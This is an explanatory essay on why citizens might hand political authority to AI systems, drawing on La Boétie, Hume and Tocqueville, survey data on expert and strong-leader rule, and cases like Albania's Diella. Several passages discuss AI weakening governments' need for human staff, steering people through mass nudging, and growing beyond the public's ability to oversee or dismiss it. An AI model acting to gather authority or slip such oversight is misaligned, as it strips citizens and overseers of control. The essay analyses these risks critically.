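# Why publics might willingly hand political authority to AI systems

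## What it means to hand political authority to an AI system

In most democracies, voters elect a parliament, the parliament passes laws and a budget, and ministers and officials carry them out. Every binding decision traces back to a person who holds office. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that learn from data to produce forecasts, text and decisions, and they are already used in this work, mostly as helpers. Citizens could go further and let such a system make the binding decisions in place of the people they elect, an arrangement called algocracy. They might vote for the change or accept it when it came.

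Political thinkers have long written about people who choose to submit. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie described voluntary servitude, in which people obey a ruler they could bring down by ceasing to cooperate. But it isn't obvious what handing authority to a machine would involve, and some of what is called AI government is much milder than that.

### Authority, power, influence and expertise

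Political authority is a recognised right to make decisions that bind everyone in a territory. Power does not require that right. A hacker who breaks into the treasury's payment system can send the housing money to another city, and an occupying army can do the same at gunpoint. Influence is weaker still. A newspaper columnist may talk a minister into a new housing plan, but the plan binds nobody until the minister signs it.

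An AI system's expertise does not by itself give it political authority. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which issues directives that give people reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates theoretical authority with a doctor, whose diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. A model that forecasts rents better than any economist is a theoretical authority on rents, but its forecasts don't oblige anyone to act. Giving it the right to decide takes a further argument, that the more competent should rule. Two older forms of government rest on that argument: technocracy, in which rulers are chosen for their expertise rather than elected, and epistocracy, in which political power is distributed according to knowledge.

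Most theorists add that a legitimate authority's directives give people a reason to comply, regardless of what the directives require. Drivers must keep to 55 miles an hour because the legislature set that limit, and they would have had to keep to 60 if it had set 60. The same idea can be used to test whether officials treat an AI model as an authority. They do if they pay out on its figures because the figures came from the model, and would have paid out just as readily on quite different ones. If they pay out because they checked the figures and found them sensible, they are using the model as an adviser.

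### From assistance to alienation

Suppose a government has €500 million a year for housing and must split it among forty districts.

Under assistance, an AI system informs or advises, and people decide. The system might only count the families on each waiting list, or it might recommend exactly how to divide all the money. In both cases the housing minister makes the decision, and can accept, amend or reject any recommendation.

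Under delegation, the AI system decides, and those who gave it the task keep the right to take it back. For example, parliament might pass a law under which the system's split takes effect automatically. A district that loses out can't get more from the minister, who no longer has the power to give it, but parliament can still repeal the law. Some arrangements that look like assistance are also delegation. If the system's plan takes effect unless the minister objects within fourteen days, it can become binding while the minister is on holiday, without any person having made the decision.

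Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that algorithms exercise political authority when they allocate welfare and mediate access to housing. They call these functions "acts of rule" and reject the idea that they are mere administration.

Delegation to unelected bodies is ordinary, though. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, report the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's point that all advanced democracies delegate widely, to constitutional courts, central banks, prosecutors and technical agencies. A defender of the housing law can fairly say that parliament has done this many times before. An opponent can answer that a central banker is a person, whom a committee can question and a government can decline to reappoint. Much then depends on who controls the system. One of the conditions for legitimate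 authority in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) is an unbroken chain of authorisation, running through institutions and infrastructure under legitimate control. The housing law might meet the first half of that condition, because voters chose the parliament that empowered the system, but fail the second if a foreign company can alter the model overnight.

Alienation is a transfer of authority that the giver has no right to take back. For example, a parliament might amend the constitution so that an AI system divides the housing budget and no later parliament has the right to change the arrangement. The system may run the same code and produce the same split as before, but parliament has lost revocability, the legal right to take delegated authority back. Revocability differs from reversibility, which is the practical ability to take authority back and govern without the delegate.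 A ministry that has let go everyone who could draw up a housing plan may still have revocability but not reversibility.

### Legitimacy and consent

A law that hands the housing budget to an AI system can be legally valid and still be morally wrong. Legitimacy is the moral justification of a claim to rule. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a ruler or procedure is rightful, and that belief may be mistaken. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in the second sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime was legitimate when people had faith in it, whether because of tradition, trust in the rulers or trust in the law.

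Surveys measure only perceived legitimacy. Suppose 80 per cent of residents think the housing system is impartial, and an auditor then finds that it has been steering money to districts that vote for the governing party. Its perceived legitimacy was high but rested on an error. Some theorists object to separating perceived from actual legitimacy so sharply. David Beetham held that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs, which makes those beliefs part of the test. The housing system still fails that test, because residents believed it should be impartial and it wasn't.

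Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Work on the European Union long distinguished two kinds, input and output, until Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third, throughput. Schmidt (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, ties input legitimacy to citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness, output legitimacy to effective policies and their results, and throughput legitimacy to how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open the process in between is. In housing policy, for example, input could be residents voting on priorities, output could be more families in decent homes, and throughput could be a published method and someone to complain to. An AI system's strongest claim to legitimacy will usually be its output. Its throughput legitimacy could be strong or weak, since a program can log every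 step it takes but can also produce a figure that nobody can explain.

The classic answer to what makes authority legitimate is consent, which can be express, tacit or hypothetical.

People give express consent by stating it, as with a vote or a signature. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, such as a board's silence when the chair proposes a date and asks for objections. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands that it does, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of dissent are not too harsh. David Hume had earlier argued against the idea that people consent to a state by continuing to live in it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who stays under the captain's orders because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The comparison doesn't settle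 the question, because people can make binding promises in order to avoid terrible outcomes, as soldiers do when they promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them.

It is hard to find tacit consent in the way people use automated government services. People who apply for a flat through an AI-run portal, with no other office to go to, don't know that applying counts as accepting the system's authority, and if they refuse, they go without a flat. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* describes such cases as the appearance of consent produced by a lack of alternatives.

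Hypothetical consent is consent that people would give under specified conditions. Immanuel Kant tested a law by asking whether everyone could have consented to it, and John Rawls developed the idea in the twentieth century. Hypothetical consent will appeal to anyone who wants to install a capable AI ruler, because it requires no vote. They can argue that any reasonable person would accept a fairer split of the housing money. Simmons objects that such arguments show at most that an institution is good to have. On his view, only actual consent gives a particular ruler the right to impose duties on particular people.

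### A signature and a veto

Suppose a housing minister has signed every plan an AI model has recommended for six years. In law the model only assists, since the minister could refuse the next plan without repealing anything. But if the minister no longer reads the plans, they are more than advice, because the minister would have signed any plan. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) connects this kind of reliance with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement, and with the opacity of the systems; the legitimacy that remains is then often procedural rather than substantive. In practice the arrangement is probably close to delegation, and in one respect it is worse than open delegation, because no parliament voted for it.

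Albania has roughly the opposite arrangement, in which a machine has a minister's title but not a minister's authority. In September 2025 a presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running a "virtual minister" called Diella, as Manila Bulletin reported in *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj objected to this, telling DW that a minister must be a physical person who answers to citizens. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court and lost. According to the court's statement of 8 October 2026, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the judges ruled mainly on jurisdictional grounds but also held that a technological tool cannot create, widen, transfer or replace public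 powers. In their detailed reasons, which Zëri covered in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), they described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement, not an office-holder or a ministry. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

So Diella counts as assistance despite its title, but that could change. In Paris in November 2026, Rama said the aim was to run public procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Ore's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. A system that awarded contracts without any official's decision would be exercising delegated authority, whether or not it had a seat in the cabinet.

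Giving an AI system only a veto still delegates political authority, because the veto is binding. Suppose ministers write the housing plan and the system can block any plan it calculates to be unaffordable, but cannot propose one. How much authority the system gains depends on what happens after a veto. If last year's plan continues, the veto protects the status quo. If all housing payments stop, ministers will write whatever plan the system lets through, and if it rejects every plan but one, it has in effect written that plan. It also matters whether parliament can override the veto.

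### Lechterman's three futures

Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, outlines three ways AI might enter politics, in an article that Interaksyon republished as *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026).

In the first, chatbots run for office. A chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM with similar intentions. Such candidates don't tire and are hard to bribe. But Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, points out that elected office involves more than answering questions and casting votes. Politicians also negotiate compromises, manage staff and sit on committees. Lechterman grants that an advanced AI agent might one day do all this better than most people, so this objection weakens as the technology improves. Politicians are also expected to take responsibility for their choices, and that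 requirement is harder to meet by improving the software.

In the second future, AI proxies for every citizen replace politicians. César Hidalgo, a physicist, proposed that people train personal bots on their own political preferences, and that the bots then negotiate and approve legislation with one another. In Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025), each agent votes on every bill, and its owner decides how much freedom to give it and when to step in. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, applies the same steps from assistance to delegation to a single voter. It starts with an assistant that recommends how to vote and moves on to a proxy that needn't consult its owner when past behaviour makes the owner's position clear. As long as owners can overrule or dismiss their proxies, they have delegated their votes without permanently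 giving up any authority.

Lechterman doubts that citizens would keep in practice the authority they formally hold, because the experts who design the algorithms would be the "de facto kingmakers". Suppose ten million proxies vote on a rent bill, and 5 per cent of them can't work out what their owners want. The designers' rule for doubtful cases then determines how those 500,000 votes are cast. If the other proxies split 4.8 million to 4.7 million, that rule decides whether the bill becomes law, and no owner can change this by dismissing a single bot. Lechterman adds that the only legitimate way to authorise the designers would probably be to elect them, which would bring back representatives under another name. Lavi concedes a version of the problem, since someone must first hold enough central power to set the system up and must then give that power away, and calls the worry serious enough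 to make the model look almost paradoxical.

The third future is algocracy, for which Lechterman uses a narrower definition than the general one. Lechterman's "algocrat" would have information about citizens' preferences but would overrule them when they conflicted with its own judgement about justice and the common good. A system that only added up those preferences, from votes or data, would not qualify.

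### The budget referendum

An imaginary referendum illustrates these distinctions. In it, 60 per cent of a country's voters approve a law under which an AI system sets the national budget. The law comes in three versions.

- In version A, parliament can repeal the law by simple majority.
- In version B, parliament can repeal it only by a two-thirds majority, and only after ten years.
- In version C, nobody can ever repeal it.

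Setting the budget is a large share of political authority in any version, because it decides what schools, police and courts have to spend. Version A is delegation, version C is alienation, and version B is alienation with an end date, followed by delegation that is hard to undo. In a parliament of 150 members, repeal takes 76 votes under version A and 100 under version B. Under version B, 51 members can therefore keep the system in place against the wishes of the other 99, although 60 per cent of voters were enough to install it.

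On the day after the vote, all three versions have the same express consent from the same people, and an opinion poll would probably find the same perceived legitimacy. They differ in what the 40 per cent who voted no can do next. Under version A, they can start campaigning for repeal immediately. Under version B, they can start building the two-thirds support they need for a vote a decade away. Under version C, they have no repeal vote to campaign for, and neither does anyone who was too young to vote.

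## Voluntary servitude and why people obey

A referendum can put an AI system in charge of a national budget, but people still have to carry the budget out. Treasury clerks have to release the money, schools have to live within their allotments, and those who voted no have to keep paying their taxes. La Boétie asked why people obey even rulers who ruin them. He wrote his essay while studying law at Orléans, probably in 1552 or 1553, and never published it. It circulated in manuscript and was printed in 1576, and the Huguenots, the French Protestants, used it as propaganda against the crown. *The Politics of Obedience* (2008) contains Harry Kurz's English translation, and *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (2013) contains an abridged version of it.

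### A ruler's borrowed strength

La Boétie argues that a tyrant has only one body, like any of his subjects, and can spy on and oppress whole cities only because his subjects help him. Some serve as his spies and soldiers, and others grow the crops and furnish the houses that he plunders. La Boétie concludes that subjects who "resolve to serve no more" are "at once freed" without having to fight, because the tyrant falls when people stop supplying him.

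La Boétie asks why people go on obeying. Sometimes an army leaves them no choice, which he finds sad but not puzzling. In other cases, he doesn't think cowardice can be the answer. Two men might fear one, and possibly ten might, but when a million people put up with a single man, often the feeblest in the nation, he concludes that they lack the desire to resist, not the courage. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a person who has little fear of the tyrant may still be very afraid of being the only one to disobey. He spends most of the essay explaining how people lost the desire to resist.

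### Habit, gifts, awe and profit

The first explanation is habit. People who lose their freedom submit because they must, and their children, who have never known anything else, obey without regret. La Boétie illustrates this with a story about Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, who raised two dogs from one litter, one in the kitchen and one in the hunting field. When he set them down before a bowl of soup and a hare, the kitchen dog ran to the soup and the hunting dog ran to the hare.

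Over time, habit can make people obey even without a tyrant. *Digital Normativity* (2019) applies this idea to algorithms, arguing that people today are still watchful about the power they give them but later generations may not be. A child who is five when an AI system takes over the housing budget will, at thirty, be a voter who has never seen a minister divide the money. Still, habit can't explain why the first generation hands over the budget, because those people remember doing without the system. La Boétie also thinks habit never works on everyone. He says a few people always feel the yoke and would invent liberty if it had vanished from the earth.

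The second explanation is that rulers win obedience with diversions and gifts. When the city of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus didn't want to sack it or pay for a garrison, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games there, and never had to use force against its people again. Roman rulers handed out wheat, wine and a coin, and the crowd cheered. La Boétie writes that the fools did not see they were getting back part of their own property.

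Cyrus set out to win people over, and an AI system's designers might not. People may still grow fond of a benefits system that pays the right amount on the right day. It is hard to say whether that fondness would be servile. La Boétie complains that the ruler pays for gifts with the people's own money, but the same is true of every public school and hospital, so the source of the money isn't enough to distinguish a bribe from a decent service.

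The third reason people obey is awe. The kings of Assyria appeared in public as rarely as possible, so that their subjects would wonder whether they were more than human. According to La Boétie, the nations under them submitted "the more readily for not knowing what sort of master they had". People also invent marvels about their rulers, as when they believed that King Pyrrhus's big toe cured diseases of the spleen.

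This explanation may fit a machine better than a king, who looks like anybody else once he leaves the palace. *Digital Normativity* points out that people mostly cannot follow how an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, gets from its inputs to its predictions. But opacity alone does not inspire awe. Someone who loses a flat because of a calculation nobody can explain may well be furious, and would be impressed only if they already thought the system was extraordinary.

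The fourth explanation, which La Boétie calls the mainspring of domination, is that a tyrant stays in power because many people profit from his rule. La Boétie thinks this protects him more than guards do, and claims that Roman emperors' own archers killed more of them than their guards saved. Five or six people have the ruler's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, with provinces to govern and public money to handle. Below them, hundreds of thousands and even millions are tied to the tyrant through the same chain. Most of them never meet him and obey whoever got them their position. La Boétie concludes that almost as many people gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty.

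The chain needs people, but not necessarily at the top. If an AI system set the budget, the company that runs it, the consultants who interpret it and the regions that gain from its formula would all have reasons to keep it, and some of them might hold the real power. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that algorithms already shape people's behaviour for the benefit of their creators, and that users have little or no power over those creators. Further automation would shorten the chain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that AI could weaken this dependence. A government that didn't need the six thousand would have fewer people to buy off and fewer who could refuse to serve, so La Boétie's remedy might not work on it.

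### Hume on opinion

Two centuries after La Boétie, David Hume started from nearly the same puzzle. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume argues that force is always on the side of the governed because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead the mamelukes, the soldiers he used to control them, through their opinions.

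Hume divides this opinion in two. Opinion of interest is the belief that government is useful and that the present one is as good as any that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is the belief that rulers are entitled to their power and people to their property. Fear and the hope of reward are secondary, because nobody fears a man or seeks his favor unless others already treat him as a ruler. This is a good criticism of La Boétie's chain, since the six hundred attach themselves to the six only because they expect everyone else to go on obeying.

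People could hold both kinds of belief about an AI system. Opinion of right is close to what political scientists now measure as perceived legitimacy. Hume thought it came largely from a government's age, since people grow attached to an ancient government and even to its old names. A new AI system would lack that attachment, though it could gain some legitimacy from the parliament that appointed it. Otherwise its authority would have to rest on opinion of interest, here the belief that it governs better than the alternative. That belief can spread because the system has improved or because people have come to despise their politicians.

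### Tocqueville's guardians

In the last part of *Democracy in America*, published in 1840, the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville warned democracies about a kind of oppression that the words "despotism" and "tyranny" didn't fit. He described equal citizens, each absorbed in private pleasures, ruled by guardians whose power is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". This power sees to their security, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns, until all that remains is to spare them "the care of thinking" and "the trouble of living". The citizens still hold elections, and console themselves for having guardians with the thought that they chose them.

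Of all the explanations, this one depends least on a tyrant. Tocqueville wrote that no emperor had ever governed this way because emperors lacked the information and the administrative machinery to direct each subject personally. AI could plausibly supply both. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI far more intelligent than today's that relieves people of the fatigue of making decisions in exchange for their autonomy. They become "happy slaves" who let it choose their dinner, their job and their vote. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern about nudging, the practice of steering people's choices without forbidding any of them. Nudging could become what the paper calls a kind of soft totalitarianism if AI did it on a huge scale. Both papers describe a possible future, and neither shows that people would accept this exchange.

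Tocqueville suspected that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones. Obedience on a few major occasions leaves most of life alone, but subjection in minor affairs comes up every day and wears people down until they give up using their own will. After that, he thought, they can't choose their rulers sensibly either. If he was right, an AI system that divides the national housing budget once a year is less dangerous than one that decides every family's housing application, even though the first controls far more money. But handing over small decisions could also have the opposite effect, since people who no longer spend their evenings on forms might have more attention left for politics.

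Tocqueville much preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable person or body holding all the powers of government, which he called the worst form democratic despotism could take. In the terms used here, he thought delegation could make people passive and alienation would be worse.

### Power that works through choices

In *Power, Freedom and Obedience in Foucault and La Boétie* (2021), the political theorist Saul Newman updates La Boétie's argument using the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault described government as the "conduct of conduct", meaning that it steers what people do while leaving them options. Newman explains that such power exists only over people who could act otherwise, so it depends on their compliance and they can undo it. Foucault called refusing to comply "voluntary inservitude", and it includes questioning the claims to truth that a form of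 power relies on.

Newman extends this to "algorithmic power", in which software tracks and directs the preferences, even political ones, of people who cooperate because it is convenient. For example, a housing portal might show each applicant three flats and put a green tick beside one of them. If nearly everyone takes the flat with the tick, whoever placed the ticks has allocated most of the housing without ordering anyone to do anything.

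This account of Foucault is open to doubt. In *Foucault and La Boétie*, Marc Schachter quotes Foucault as writing that voluntary servitude is not the crucial problem of power. Schachter could find only two places where Foucault names La Boétie, both in a reply to a critic of his reading of *Don Quixote*. Schachter also thinks the two men had different targets, because La Boétie was obsessed with the single figure of the tyrant and Foucault studied how management spread through ordinary life. That difference matters for AI regardless of what Foucault had read. La Boétie compared the tyrant to a colossus that falls when people take away its pedestal. If power consists of a thousand defaults and green ticks, it is much less clear what support people would have to withdraw.

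Newman concedes something more damaging, which is that La Boétie does not deal with the real costs of organised dissent.

### A town of unwilling taxpayers

"Resolve to serve no more" is addressed to a crowd, since the adjective is plural in the French that Schachter quotes, *soiés resolus*. A people might free itself by resolving to do so, but each member can make that decision only for themselves.

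Suppose a ruler taxes each of a town's 100 households €500, and every household would like to refuse. If at least 60 refuse, the collectors can't cope and the refusers pay nothing. If fewer than 60 refuse, each refuser pays the tax and a €1,500 fine, or €2,000 in all. So every household would refuse if it knew that at least 59 others would.

But no household knows whether enough others will refuse. A household that puts the chance at 50 per cent expects refusing to cost it half of €2,000, or €1,000, so it pays the €500 instead. Refusing is cheaper only if the household is more than 75 per cent sure that enough others will join in. If all 100 households are less sure than that, the ruler collects €50,000 from a town where he has no supporters.

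This is voluntary servitude in the sense that the households together could end the tax tomorrow. But none of them could end it alone, and each has a sensible reason to pay. Habit, gifts and awe play no part. The ruler doesn't have to be human either, since a program that automatically fined every household that refused alone would keep the town in the same position.

La Boétie came close to seeing this. Under a tyrant, he writes, those who love liberty are ineffective however many they are, because they "are not known to one another". He recalls the god Momus, who complained that the maker of man had not put a little window in the heart so that others could read his thoughts. Hume came closer when he wrote that any power a tyrant has beyond his own physical strength must rest either on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others".

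Presumptions of this kind can be badly wrong. In Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems secure can lose its support after a trivial event. On a street of ten households, for example, the first might refuse a tax whatever happens, the second once one household has refused, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up refusing. But if the second household is slightly more cautious and also waits for two refusals, only the first refuses. Nine of the ten households feel exactly the same in both cases, but a visitor would think the street rebellious in the first and loyal in the second.

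People may also obey because they don't know what they are obeying. Residents who accept a housing system because they think it is impartial haven't agreed to any hidden favouritism. La Boétie acknowledges that people lose their liberty through deception as well as force, but adds, rather harshly, that they mostly deceive themselves.

Many later theorists, especially Marxists, used ideology to explain the same puzzle, which Michael Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* describes as the fact that maltreated people do not always reject their maltreatment. In the version of the theory that Rosen attacks, societies produce false beliefs in their members because those beliefs help to maintain the society. According to Herzog's *Review of On Voluntary Servitude* (1997), Rosen thinks no such theory can meet ordinary standards of scientific explanation. Lorna Finlayson, in *On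 Mountains and Molehills* (2014), regrets that Rosen turns instead to rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by what benefits each person, as in the tax example. *The Explanatory Power of Ideology* defends the older concept, arguing that it explains a great deal once it covers the ideas of revolutionaries as well as those that support an oppressive order.

The two kinds of explanation can both be true. Both predict orderly compliance in public, so compliance alone is not evidence for either, but they predict different votes in a secret ballot. People who obey an AI government only because they expect others to obey should vote against it, while people who obey out of habit or gratitude should vote to keep it.

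### Deference without servitude

Most people take tablets whose chemistry they don't understand, because a doctor told them to. Many countries let a central bank set interest rates. Calling either of these servitude would be silly, and a defender of AI government will say the same about giving an AI control of the budget.

La Boétie thinks it reasonable to be grateful to someone who has protected a country with foresight and courage, and even to give up some comfort in that person's honour. But he calls it imprudent to go on to obey that person habitually and grant him special powers, because this moves him from a position where he was doing good to one where he can do evil. The people of Syracuse gave Dionysius command of their army when they were in danger from Carthage. He came home victorious, treated his fellow citizens as if they were the conquered enemy, and made himself first king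 and then tyrant. Deferring to him about the war may well have been sensible, but command of the army also gave him the means to rule them in everything else.

Deference differs from servitude in what happens if the service goes bad, not in the quality of the service, since a kind master may look after people as well as a good doctor does. A patient who isn't getting better can notice, ask for a second opinion and find another doctor, and the doctor never had a say over the patient's house or vote. A central bank is a harder case, because no citizen can opt out of the interest rate. But outsiders can compare inflation with the bank's target, and a legislature can change the bank's goal or its powers. Deference is reasonable when people have evidence of competence that doesn't come from the authority itself, and when they could stop deferring without great hardship and would do so if the evidence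 turned against the authority. They needn't check every decision. A patient who follows each instruction without question is still deferring if they would leave after a string of wrong diagnoses, but if they would stay regardless, the relationship has become something like servitude.

An AI system could meet this standard for some tasks, but doing so gets harder as the system becomes more capable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds that fiduciary theory, which treats those in power as trustees acting for others, is the political theory most open to AI governance within limits. But trustees need someone who can oversee and dismiss them, and a large gap in capability threatens both. If a budget's effects take twenty years to appear, and only the system can forecast them, the public can't spot a bad budget the way a patient notices that the tablets don't work.

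The line can therefore be crossed without any change in the law. Under version A of the budget referendum, 76 members of parliament can end the system on any sitting day. To use that power, they need a way to tell a bad budget from a good one without relying on the system. Each also needs to believe that 75 colleagues will vote the same way, and a member who fears standing alone is in much the same position as a household with a tax bill.

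## Public support for rule by experts and strong leaders

If Hume was right that rulers depend on opinion, an AI government would need many people to think well of it. Attitudes toward unelected human rulers give some idea of where that support might come from. Pollsters have asked about rule by experts, business people, generals and strong leaders for decades, and many respondents like at least one of these options. It is harder to tell how much authority they would hand over, because their answers vary widely with the wording of the question.

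### Stealth democracy

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that for Americans, "the last thing people want is to be more involved in political decision making." Reformers, by contrast, often assume that citizens are unhappy with politics because they have too little say in it. According to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, people think that most of the country agrees about what government should achieve, so they take political quarrels as a sign that somebody is looking after himself. They would like honest, disinterested people to run things quietly. They take part in politics reluctantly, only to keep greedy politicians in check, and would gladly stop if they trusted the people in charge.

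The evidence comes partly from survey statements that respondents could accept or reject:

- Elected officials should stop talking and act.
- Compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles.
- Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions.
- Government would run better if unelected, independent experts made them, and not politicians or the people.

In a representative sample of Americans, 93.5 per cent agreed with at least one of three such statements and 76 per cent with two or more. Agreement doesn't necessarily mean support for unelected rule, because the complaints about talk and compromise don't mention it. Someone who is only tired of speeches counts towards the 93.5 per cent. The respondents also didn't want to abolish politicians. When Hibbing and Theiss-Morse asked them to place themselves between direct democracy and government by institutions,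 respondents chose the middle. They wanted some power to move from elected officials to the people.

*Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* raises the possibility that some Americans who hold stealth beliefs dislike disagreement and also want a leader who will fight hard to protect them and their interests. Such people would have little reason to support rule by a neutral expert or a neutral machine.

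### Would people join in if politics were cleaner?

If people take part in politics only to restrain crooks, as the stealth thesis holds, they should lose interest when there are fewer crooks. *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) tested this prediction on 404 Americans in September 2008. The researchers asked each person whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence on politics, and then asked the same question supposing these groups had more influence.

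Only 8 per cent fitted the stealth pattern, meaning they would be less interested in politics if it were cleaner and more interested if it were dirtier. The reverse was true of 62 per cent, and the remaining 30 per cent gave the same answer both times. When the question was about joining a discussion with a member of Congress, people with the reverse pattern outnumbered the stealth group by more than eleven to one.

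This is strong evidence against the stealth thesis, but both versions of the question appeared on one screen, always in the same order, and people can tell a pollster they would be more interested in politics without having to act on it. Neblo and colleagues therefore also studied how people responded to real invitations to an online session with their own representative. Many more people were willing to take part than expected, and the keenest were those least likely to engage in ordinary party politics.

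Neblo and colleagues acknowledge that stealth beliefs are common. They wrote a mirror image of each stealth statement, such as that the people and their representatives should have the final say over unelected experts. Responses to the two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, although one would expect people who accepted the stealth statements to reject the mirror images. They conclude that the mirror statements measure how people think democracy should work, while the stealth statements measure what they would settle for given the politics they have. If so, people who accepted an AI government might also be settling for it, given their current politics.

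### Experts

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) draws on interviews with 30,861 people in 24 countries between February and May 2023, according to the Daily Journal. In the median country, 58 per cent thought it would be a good system for experts, not elected officials, to make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. About eight in ten Hungarians and Indians agreed, compared with roughly four in ten people in Brazil, France and Israel. Support had risen in most of the countries since 2017. Pew suggests the pandemic may have contributed. In the United States, 59 per cent of those who thought public health officials had handled it well favoured expert rule, compared with 35 per cent of those who thought they had handled it badly.

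But a median of 77 per cent also approved of government by elected representatives, and 70 per cent approved of citizens voting directly on major issues. Respondents rated each system separately, so they could approve of all three. In a country with exactly these median figures, at least 35 per cent of people would approve both of elected representatives making the laws and of experts deciding instead of them. Some of them probably want experts to have more influence within a democracy, but the question didn't offer that option.

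The newest World Values Survey figures from Greece also suggest that more people want governments to follow evidence than want experts to replace governments. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) reports interviews with 1,200 Greeks in spring 2025. Seven in ten agreed that public policies should follow scientific data and not political preferences, while 25.5 per cent liked the idea of technocrats making decisions instead of the government, up 5.4 points since 2017.

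Support for rule by experts also depends on whom the experts would replace. In the American round of the World Values Survey in 2017, about 52 per cent said it would be very or fairly good to have experts make decisions instead of the government. In December 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 61 per cent of Americans thought the people, "not experts or elites", should make most political decisions. Opinion may have shifted in those eight years, but the two results are compatible, because someone can prefer experts to politicians and still prefer that the public decide.

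Survey respondents may call expert rule "good" because they admire experts or because they dislike politicians, and political scientists have tried to separate these motives. *Technocratic Attitudes* (2017), by Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella, linked support for expert decision-making in European Union states to low trust in political institutions. *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (2022), by Bertsou and Daniele Caramani, went beyond the single survey question by measuring three components of technocratic attitudes in nine European democracies: belief in expertise, elitism and dislike of politics.

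Bertsou's *Bring in the Experts?* (2022) divided policymaking into stages and found that people want independent experts to design and carry out policy more than to decide it. In the housing example, the experts would draw up several ways of splitting the €500 million, the minister would choose one, and the experts would make sure the money arrived. This is much closer to assistance than to delegation, even though experts do most of the work.

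### Strong leaders

Strong leaders are less popular than experts, at least when the question mentions their freedom from checks on their power. Across 24 countries, Pew found that a median of 26 per cent approved of a leader who could make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Support was higher in most middle-income countries, reaching two-thirds in India, and in 15 of the 24 countries it was higher among people with less education. In Greece, diaNEOsis found that approval of a leader free from control by parliament or elections had roughly doubled since 2017, to 17.7 per cent.

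Support is much higher on other questions. In Ipsos' *Populism Report 2025* (2025), 47 per cent of people across the countries surveyed agreed that fixing their country required a strong leader willing to break the rules. In an INSCOP poll described in Dumitrescu's *Nearly half of Romanians would accept authoritarian regime that ensured order, stability* (2026), 46.3 per cent of Romanians would accept an authoritarian regime if it brought more order and stability, while 47.2 per cent preferred democracy even with more conflict. But only 18 per cent of Americans favoured authoritarian government when Ipsos defined it as one in which leaders had little accountability and no set time limit in office, according to EconoTimes' *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (2026).

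These polls cover different countries, so wording can't explain the whole gap. Still, the Ipsos and INSCOP questions that drew high support mention a promised benefit, either fixing the country or restoring order, while the American definition lists the drawbacks. Poll results about AI could differ in a similar way depending on whether the question describes "a system that ends corruption" or "a system that nobody can vote out".

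Support also depends on who the leader is. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) compares American surveys from 2021, 2023 and 2025. Under President Biden, support for such leaders was fairly low in both parties and fell among Republicans, but it rose among Republicans after Donald Trump returned to office.

### What voters do when democracy has a price

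Nearly everyone praises democracy when asked. In King's College London's *Democracy in theory and practice* (2023), 96 per cent of Iranians and 91 per cent of Chinese respondents called it a good way of governing their country. To find out how much people would give up for democracy, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) asked 1,691 Americans to choose between imaginary candidates for a state legislature.

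Each respondent made 16 choices between candidates. The candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies varied at random, and in some contests one candidate also took a position that violated a democratic principle. For example, the candidate might say that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or prosecute journalists who accused him of misconduct without revealing their sources. Most respondents had correctly rated such practices as undemocratic weeks earlier, so they could generally recognise the violations.

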